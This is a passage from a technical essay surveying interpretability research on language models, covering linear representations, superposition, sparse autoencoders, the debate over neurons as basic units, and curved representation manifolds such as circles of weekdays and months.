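Examples may sometimes convey a concept in place of a statement. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine an AI system that looks for the reason people in a community are dying younger. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure as instances of the cause. No human category covers these, but people might learn the system's category from enough examples. If the category then predicted early deaths in another town, this would be good evidence that it corresponded to something real, and a failed prediction might reveal an error. Patterns inside language models can rarely be checked so clearly against outside events.

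Cappelen and Dever also deny that Davidson's method must always produce a translation. We might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories match its categories. They add that the method may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on beliefs and desires that these systems may lack. They have since argued that language models do have beliefs and desires, and if they are right, this second point is weaker.

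Other philosophers reject Davidson's argument for reasons unrelated to AI. Wang, in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, says the argument refutes only one notion of a conceptual scheme, which comes from W. V. O. Quine. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from "there are no untranslatable languages" to "there are no alternative schemes".

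The objection seems strongest against the idea of a completely alien mind. We already understand most of what language models write, so a xeno-representation would be a gap in a largely shared conceptual scheme. People fill smaller gaps like this whenever they learn a new concept.

### How human a model's concepts are

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues agree that much of what models represent should therefore be familiar. Some people also expect the remaining differences to disappear as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the differences will grow once models surpass us, and that a meaningless change to a prompt can still cause errors that people find hard to explain.

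Their best examples don't transfer well to language models. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so its training did little to push it toward human concepts. Language models learn largely from human writing, which makes them much more likely to form such concepts. But developers also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards any method that gets the right answer and leaves more room for unfamiliar concepts.

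Better-than-human results don't settle the question either. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Their proof has a version in Lean, a language people designed for checking proofs by computer. While looking for the proof, the agents may have used distinctions that nobody has named, but people can state and check the result in existing terms.

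However, a model can use a human word in an unfamiliar way. Hewitt, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, describes a model that gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained on very short answers. When asked for "a lack answer", the model became terse. Models more plausibly have many slightly different versions of our concepts than many concepts we couldn't understand. If so, labels like "sentiment-M" will probably be useful more often than the search for xeno-representations.

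### When a new word is only jargon

AI Humanist, a newsletter that discusses work by Luciano Floridi and Anna Nobre, notes that an unfamiliar word for a new idea gives little help to readers who are already struggling with the idea. This is one reason new sciences borrow terms from established ones.

A coined word can also make an idea seem like a discovery. Pierucci and colleagues name several ways groups of AI agents might organise themselves, including the "crystalloid", the "mycelioid" and the "fluidoid", but these are hypothetical too. Readers could easily assume that researchers had observed them, which is the mistake critics of reification warn about.

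Cappelen and Dever explain why defining a new word may not give people the concept it expresses. We could stipulate that "gloobish" describes anything with whatever feature makes a certain AI system turn on a red light. We could similarly stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knows no Greek can understand the second definition without knowing what those words mean. For a new word to be worth having, its users need to acquire the concept itself, and Cappelen and Dever think it is unclear how people could do this with an AI system's concepts.

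Hewitt and colleagues expect unhelpful words to fall out of use. This may be too optimistic, since researchers still use "feature" to mean several different things. But that example also shows that familiar words can be as confusing as new ones.

"Gene" is a more encouraging precedent. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined the word in 1909 for whatever accounts for inherited traits, without saying what genes were made of. It was useful because breeders could test claims about genes, for instance by predicting that about a quarter of the offspring of a certain cross would have white flowers. A label for a pattern in a model could be useful in the same way if it came with a procedure for finding the pattern and predictions about new inputs. Biologists later learned that genes consist of DNA and that some of them overlap or come in separate pieces. They still use the word, though they disagree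 about its exact definition.

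## Whether the basic unit is a direction or a neuron

Anyone who labels a pattern in a model has already decided what counts as one pattern. Most researchers have looked for directions in activation space. More recently, several groups have argued that individual neurons, which much of the field had given up on, are good units.

The choice of unit matters for the charge of reification. A neuron is part of the model, and researchers can measure how strongly it fires without training anything. But a model's activation space contains infinitely many directions, so researchers need a method for picking some out, and part of what they find may come from the method.

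### Concepts as directions

The idea that concepts are directions is older than large language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues studied word vectors, which a small network learns from which words appear near each other in text. They found that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen". Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" therefore gave a vector close to the one for "queen".

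The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to language models. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that people use the name for three different claims:

- pairs such as "man" and "woman", or "king" and "queen", all differ in the same direction;
- a linear probe can read the concept from an activation;
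- adding a vector to an activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues connect the three by defining a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. A word's score is the final activation multiplied by the word's vector, so the difference between the scores of "queen" and "king" is the activation multiplied by the difference between their vectors. If "woman" minus "man" points the same way, one direction predicts the choice in both pairs, so it works as a probe. For steering, they use pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that adding a direction shared by all such pairs shifts the odds of female words without shifting, for example, the odds of French words.

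They also show that angles between directions mean little by themselves. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and a word's vector is (1, 1), which gives a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If we double the first number in every activation and halve the first number in every word's vector, the score is 4 × ½ + 1 × 1, which is still 3. The model makes the same predictions even though the angles have changed.

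Park and colleagues choose a way of measuring angles that puts the directions for independent concepts at right angles. Language and gender, for example, are independent because they can vary separately, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. Under this measure, the direction used to read a concept from the model is the same as the direction used to steer the model's output toward it.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two words' representations lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A direction computed from French and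 Spanish words also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male–female direction didn't. Adding more and more of the male–female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

This is good evidence for directions at the last step, where the model scores words, but Park and colleagues didn't study the middle layers. Their definition also leaves out many concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that no pairs of single words differ only in truthfulness. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar point about the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and it is hard to say what the bridge's opposite would be.

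*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. For example, someone who treats the stretched and unstretched activations above as the same can still say that a concept is a direction, but not that two concepts are at right angles.

### Categories and hierarchies

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues represent "animal" by its own vector instead of a difference between two words, so the concept doesn't need an opposite. Categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile then form the corners of a solid shape. They also argue that the step from "animal" to "mammal" should be at right angles to the "animal" vector, because narrowing the kind of animal shouldn't change whether something is an animal. They report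 this geometry for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these results are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions, and appear even where they shouldn't. For example, suppose the vectors for "dog", "cat", "robin" and "trout" are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), which are all at right angles to each other. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly at right angles.

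Let "animal" be the average of the four, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and "mammal" the average of dog and cat, (½, ½, 0, 0). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). Its dot product with "animal" is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, so the two are at right angles. Replacing "mammal" with the average of dog and trout also gives a right angle, even though "dog or trout" isn't a level in any hierarchy of animals. The published method is more elaborate than taking averages, but right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy unless arbitrary groups of words lack them.

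Better evidence comes from predictions that could fail. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) learned linear maps in the middle layers from items to the categories that contain them. They trained the maps for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right category for 68% of places, 93% of organisations and 52% of research topics.

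They also intervened on the model. After the text "Paris is part of", for instance, they would subtract the vector for being part of France, add the one for Germany, and check whether "Germany" became more likely than "France". Such changes worked for 67% of places but only 35% of research topics. They could make the model identify the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player, but it still identified LeBron James as a basketball player when they tried to change his sport to tennis.

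The hierarchy therefore seems real, though imperfect, even if the claim about right angles turns out to be wrong. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchy to how often words appear near each other. On this account, broad distinctions produce the largest differences between vectors and finer distinctions produce smaller ones. This pattern doesn't require exact right angles.

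### More features than dimensions

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other. A model that can write about tax law, knitting and medieval Spain probably needs many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, models represent the extra concepts by using directions that are only almost at right angles.

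The simplest case has three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Arrange them like the spokes of a wheel, 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features' vectors. We read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's vector. Each vector's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two, and this −0.5 is the interference.

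| Active features | Activation | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference does no harm, because a network can treat negative readings as zero. When two are active, each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

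How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If three features are each active half the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on half of all inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, two or more are active on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or 1% of the inputs with any active feature. Representing a third feature could be worth such rare errors. Most texts mention neither knitting nor medieval Spain, and very few mention both, so language seems well suited to this arrangement.

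Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. If the two coordinates above were neurons, the first would respond to all three features. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. Two features at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so they fit into two dimensions without superposition, yet both neurons respond to both features. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions.

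### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many features fit into a given number of dimensions. They distinguish two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a model stores features linearly, meaning that each activation is a sum of feature vectors weighted by how active the features are. The second is that the features are linearly accessible, meaning that a linear probe can read each one with a small error.

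Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of dimensions. Older mathematical results show that d on the order of k log(m/k) is enough if the features can be read by any method. Garg and colleagues prove that for reading the features with linear probes, d on the order of k² log m is enough, and d must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

The formulas leave out constant factors, which depend on how much error is tolerable. The values below are calculated with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1. They aren't estimates for real models, and only comparisons within a column mean much.

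| Features (m) | Active at once (k) | Enough for any reader | Needed for linear probes | Enough for linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 1 million | 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,072 |

Representing a thousand times as many features requires only about 1.5 times as many dimensions. With linear probes, doubling the number of features active at once quadruples the sufficient number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues show that giving the probe a threshold, as a neuron has, doesn't help much. The theorem shows that superposition could hold an enormous number of features in a readable form, but it doesn't show that trained models use it that way.

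The proof also distinguishes the vector that stores a feature from the vector that reads it, called a probe. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still read both perfectly, because each scores 1 against its own feature and 0 against the other. So even if the hypothesis is true, "the direction for cat" can mean either the storage vector or the probe. The probe is used to detect cats, and the storage vector is added to make the model write about them.

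### What sparse autoencoders found

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover features stored in superposition. An autoencoder has a reading vector and a writing vector for each feature, and its training penalises the total strength of the features it uses.

In the example with three spokes, an activation caused by B is at (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that described it with a horizontal and a vertical feature would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total. With a feature that points along B, it would need a strength of 1. The penalty therefore pushes the learned features toward the spokes. If many features were usually active together, the penalty might push the learned features somewhere else.

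In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reported that features found this way could be used to steer a small model predictably and were largely the same in different models. A larger set of features gave a more detailed picture. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reports that features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, and that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was close to others about San Francisco and California.

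Early signs suggested that these lists left a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then typically predicted about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation used to train the original. These figures depend on uncertain extrapolation, but they suggest that a reconstruction can look close and still lose much of what the model uses.

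A more basic worry is that sparse autoencoders also give plausible features for networks with random weights, as researchers found in 2025. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to succeed by chance.

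An untrained network still receives real text, so a feature for a certain word may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the feature.

### The return to neurons

A principled reason to think that neurons are special is that the model applies its non-linear function to each one separately, so mixing two neurons before that step would change the result. In the residual stream, we could rotate the coordinates, adjust the model's weights to match, and get the same outputs.

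The argument against treating neurons as the basic unit was that they seemed impossible to understand. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that year could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour took about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made verbs agree with their subjects.

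In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project and helped discover some of the best-known evidence for superposition. In current models a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata didn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

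Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

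Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit in an image model, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says no later neuron reads that combination.

In the last layer of the same image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make that layer hard to interpret. The result may also explain why *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found neurons a poor basis for explaining AlexNet, another early image model. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more concepts to represent.

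*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic tests in November on another Qwen model, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of this model's neurons are divided into groups, and a router chooses a few groups for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

They then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped cases with similar causes and effects into "modes", so a neuron that fires for two kinds of text has only one mode if its causes and effects are the same for both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

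Finally, the researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since a description like "Colorado" rules out most random text. A harder test was to simulate the neuron token by token. Replacing a neuron with its simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it, though only for strong activations.

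Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens, Anthropic's method for finding the words an activation disposes a model to say, to interpret what neurons add to the stream. They tested three common objections:

- **Neurons mix unrelated concepts.** They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
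- **The meaning of a neuron's output changes between layers.** When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts are spread over too many neurons to follow.** It usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

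### What counts as one job

One of Shone and Dunlap's examples shows how much these results depend on definitions. A neuron in a Llama model helps produce "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher would say the neuron had two unrelated jobs if they looked at its inputs, but only one, adding "John", if they looked at its output.

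Both descriptions are accurate, so the older and newer studies contradict each other less sharply than their numbers suggest. The older studies are mostly about what makes a neuron fire, while Shone and Dunlap study what it contributes. The contribution seems more relevant to how a model works, but someone who wants to use the neuron to detect passages about the Bible needs to know what makes it fire.

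Cammarata treats the 90% figure as a rough guide because it depends on thresholds. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly on text about the ship, but it also activates weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The figure also depends on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing.

Calling an offshoot "related" is also risky, because people are good at finding connections. "Iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated until someone mentions "diy". Cammarata watched neurons develop during training, which is better evidence than a plausible explanation, but an auditor who sees only the final neuron might find a link between almost any two groups of texts.

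*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also questions how sparse neurons are. It measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token to keep the rise in error within the 2.9% limit. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear description, nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts. Researchers can reply that a particular behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons, as subject–verb agreement does.

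In two mixture-of-experts models, the same critics found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens into different groups of neurons. If a group receives mostly computer code, a neuron in it will appear to specialise in code. The critics haven't checked whether routing has the same effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the choice of test data. One purpose of interpretability is to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and a neuron that is easy to describe on ordinary text may do something else on unusual prompts.

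### What would decide between them

Part of the dispute is whether neurons combine unrelated concepts arbitrarily, and two experiments could help settle it. The first is to train the same model several times from different random starting points. If models pack concepts together just because they rarely interfere, the combinations should differ between runs. If neurons instead come to respond to more concepts by generalising, the concepts in each combination should be related in every run. The second experiment is to examine copies of the model saved earlier in training, which should show how one concept led to another if neurons generalise.

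Researchers could also show judges sets of texts that each activate one real neuron, mixed with artificial sets that combine texts from two different neurons. If the judges found a single function for the artificial sets nearly as often as for the real ones, the 90% figure would mostly reflect how the judges interpret texts, not how the model works.

The dispute is also about which units give better explanations. To compare them, researchers could use equal numbers of neurons, autoencoder features and random directions, and test which best predict the effects of interventions on new and unusual prompts. Random directions are an important control because, if the same procedure found equally neat modes in them, the neatness would come from the procedure. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines.

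*Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes another possible test, which pushes activations toward a candidate direction and appears to distinguish real feature directions from others. Researchers could apply it to neurons' output vectors as well as to autoencoder features.

The results of Arora and colleagues suggest that autoencoder features and the same number of neurons predict about equally well. If so, neurons would be the better choice, because they come with the model, while autoencoders need extra training and risk introducing artefacts. Autoencoder features would be worth those drawbacks if they predicted much more than neurons.

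But even if neurons proved to be the better basic unit, directions would still be necessary. The residual stream has only several thousand dimensions, so the output vectors of 286,000 neurons can't all be at right angles, and no later layer could recover each neuron's contribution separately. Later layers have to read combinations, which are directions or, in some cases, curves through several dimensions. In Geiger and colleagues' small network, for example, no set of units matched the algorithm until the researchers rotated the space. A pattern such as "this text is in Spanish" may therefore be a direction that hundreds of neurons help to write, even if each neuron has one clear function.

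## Curved representations and the theories that predict their shape

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months in another. A circle keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas placing the days in order along a single direction would put them at opposite ends. Researchers call a curve or curved surface of this kind a representation manifold.

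### The days of the week as a circle

Seven equal steps around a circle are about 51.4 degrees each. If Monday is at 0 degrees, the other days have these positions:

| Day | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) |

"Two days after" is then a rotation by 102.9 degrees, whatever the starting day. This rotation turns a point (x, y) into (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y). It takes Monday to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday, and Saturday to about (1, 0), which is Monday, so the week wraps around without a special rule for Sunday.

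Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the activation to points off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

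The intervention shows that these models get the day from the circle, but not that they find the answer by rotating it. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as expected from guessing.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of these models, uses a different method. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of an activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer "14". The circle of months was present at the word "August", but at the position where the model works out the answer, it appeared only several layers after the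 addition.

For the addition, the model uses other circles, including ones that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 steps, and represents a number by its position on each. On the circle of ten, 4 and 14 share a point, so that circle gives the last digit. Just 28 neurons in one layer carry out this addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Even when the model gave the wrong month, the researchers could often recover the right sum, which suggests that many errors occur when the model converts the number back to a month. A circle of months makes one method of calculation possible, but researchers have to trace the calculation to find out whether the model uses it.

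### Counting the characters in a line

The most complete account of how a model uses a curve comes from Anthropic. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to end a line in text with a fixed line width. This is harder for a model than for a person because the model receives tokens without their lengths.

In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters with the space, so the word fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To decide correctly, the model has to count the characters so far, compare the count with the line width, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

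Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each count of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Ten sparse autoencoder features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. The model uses many attention heads to compute the count. Heads in the first layer make rough estimates by counting the tokens since the last line break, assuming about four characters per token, and correcting for long and short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the result.

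The line width is represented on a curve similar to the one for the character count, at the token that marks the previous line break. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product, which can detect a match between positions on these curves. As a simplified example, suppose each character moves the count 2 degrees around a circle, so that a count of 45 is at 90 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a head rotates the count by 10 degrees, the two vectors point the same way and their dot product is at its highest. It is lower for counts of 40 or 50, so this head responds most when five characters remain. If the count and width were ordinary numbers, their product would keep growing with the count, from 45 × 50 = 2,250 to 49 × 50 = 2,450, with no peak to mark the end of the line.

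The curve bends through extra dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart than a simple circle would. On a circle, the vectors for counts of 45 and 46 would be almost identical and therefore hard to distinguish. The model also uses several heads with different offsets. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but together the heads can distinguish the two cases.

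Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular sets of dimensions, as if one were plotted across a page and the other up it. A straight boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits on the line from those where it doesn't. With 8 characters left, "tin", which needs 4, falls on one side, and "aluminum", which needs 9, falls on the other. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

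The researchers supported this account with interventions. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count seriously damaged only line-break predictions. Replacing the count with a different one changed whether the model ended the line. They also used the mechanism to create an illusion by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. In files that record code changes, these characters can mark a place from which to start counting, and some counting heads attend to them. The insertion diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the line break, while most other pairs of characters had a smaller effect.

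This is unusually strong evidence, because the account explains each main step and led to a new way of making the model fail. The account is still incomplete, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles words that take more than one token. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models from four other families and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

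### Training a model on a shape

If these shapes matter, making them more regular should improve a model's answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). For questions about months, they trained the model to move its activations closer to ideal positions on the number circles, without any feedback on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% it reached with ordinary training on the correct answers. On line-breaking, the same approach cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary training cut it to 4.6.

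However, when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy on months rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The circles were a good guide to what to train, but training on their shape must also have changed something else that the answers depend on. They recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most.

### Shapes that change with the question

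The days, months and character counts each came from a separate study. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare several possible shapes for the same content. Researchers first specify how far apart any two values would be on each shape. For example, 1 January and 31 December are at opposite ends of a line but next to each other on a circle. If the shape is a set of clusters, such as the four seasons, two dates in the same season are at distance zero and all other pairs are equally far apart. Researchers then look for a linear projection of the activations that matches these distances, and test the fit on examples that weren't used to find the projection.

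In one experiment, small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models received short texts about three people's birthdays, followed by a question. A circle fitted the models' representations best when the question was about the order of the dates, and clusters fitted best when it was about who was born in a particular season. Because the question comes after the dates, it changes the shape only at later positions, where the model is preparing its answer.

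Adding noise to the dimensions that held a shape made the models' answers worse, while equal noise in random dimensions made little difference. This suggests that models use the information in those dimensions, but not that they depend on that exact shape. The scores for different shapes were often close, and the method can only compare shapes that someone has proposed.

### Distance along a curve

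A theory of these shapes should explain why a concept forms a circle, a line or something else. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell and colleagues (2025) start from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations. It is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Modell and colleagues suppose that, for nearby values of a concept, the similarity between their activations falls as the distance between the values grows.

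From this and some technical assumptions, they prove that the shortest path along the manifold has the same length as the shortest path between the values in the concept itself, up to a choice of unit. For example, July is twice as far from January as April is. If the months lie on a circle of radius 1, the distances along the circle have this ratio, at 3.14 to July and 1.57 to April. The straight-line distances are 2 and 1.41, so the line to July is only 1.41 times as long as the line to April.

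The theorem therefore gives a way to measure distance on a curve, but researchers still have to propose which distances a model will use. They might propose that the months form a cycle, or that two historical years are further apart the more time separates them.

### Shapes derived from the statistics of text

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the distances from how often words appear near each other. They find that how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how many months apart they are. After adjusting for how common each word is, January and February appear together about as often as June and July.

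A small example with seasons shows how this produces a circle. Suppose the score for how strongly two seasons are associated in text is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The average score is 0.45. The following vectors have dot products equal to the scores minus this average, apart from rounding:

| Season | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate |
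|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.71 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.71 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.71 | −0.22 |

For winter and spring, only the third coordinates contribute, which gives −0.05, or 0.4 − 0.45. The first two coordinates place the seasons evenly around a circle, and the third adds a ripple that rises and falls twice a year. The scores produce a circle because every season has the same relation to its neighbours.

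Karkada and colleagues prove the general version for word vectors. Concepts that repeat in a cycle give circles with smaller ripples, and sequences with two ends, such as historical years, give open curves with ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched both the activations of large language models and word vectors trained on Wikipedia. This also helps explain why GPT-2 has a circle of weekdays that it can't use for arithmetic, because a model can acquire the circle just by learning which words occur together.

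The months still formed a circle even after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the time of year, and each month's associations with those words are enough to place it on the circle.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords appear together changes little if both are shifted up or down by the same amount, or if both are inverted. From this, the theory predicts that the 12 major and 12 minor chords form interleaved circles, and vectors learned from the chorales matched the predicted positions almost perfectly. For stars and other celestial objects, the theory predicts patterns of waves on a sphere, and the researchers found these patterns in five of the seven language models they examined.

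Some of these tests are stronger than others. For a transformer trained on chords, Storan and colleagues estimated the statistics from the model's own activations, so the result shows that the activations have the expected symmetry but isn't an independent prediction from text. For celestial objects, they used vectors based on the text of four astronomy books. These vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the objects' true positions in the sky, well short of a perfect match but about what they expected from so little text.

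The theory also does not explain how a model uses the shape. It predicts that the months form a circle, but not that Llama will convert the months to numbers and add them. Fixed word statistics alone also cannot explain why dates form a circle for one question and clusters for another.

### Tracking a hidden state

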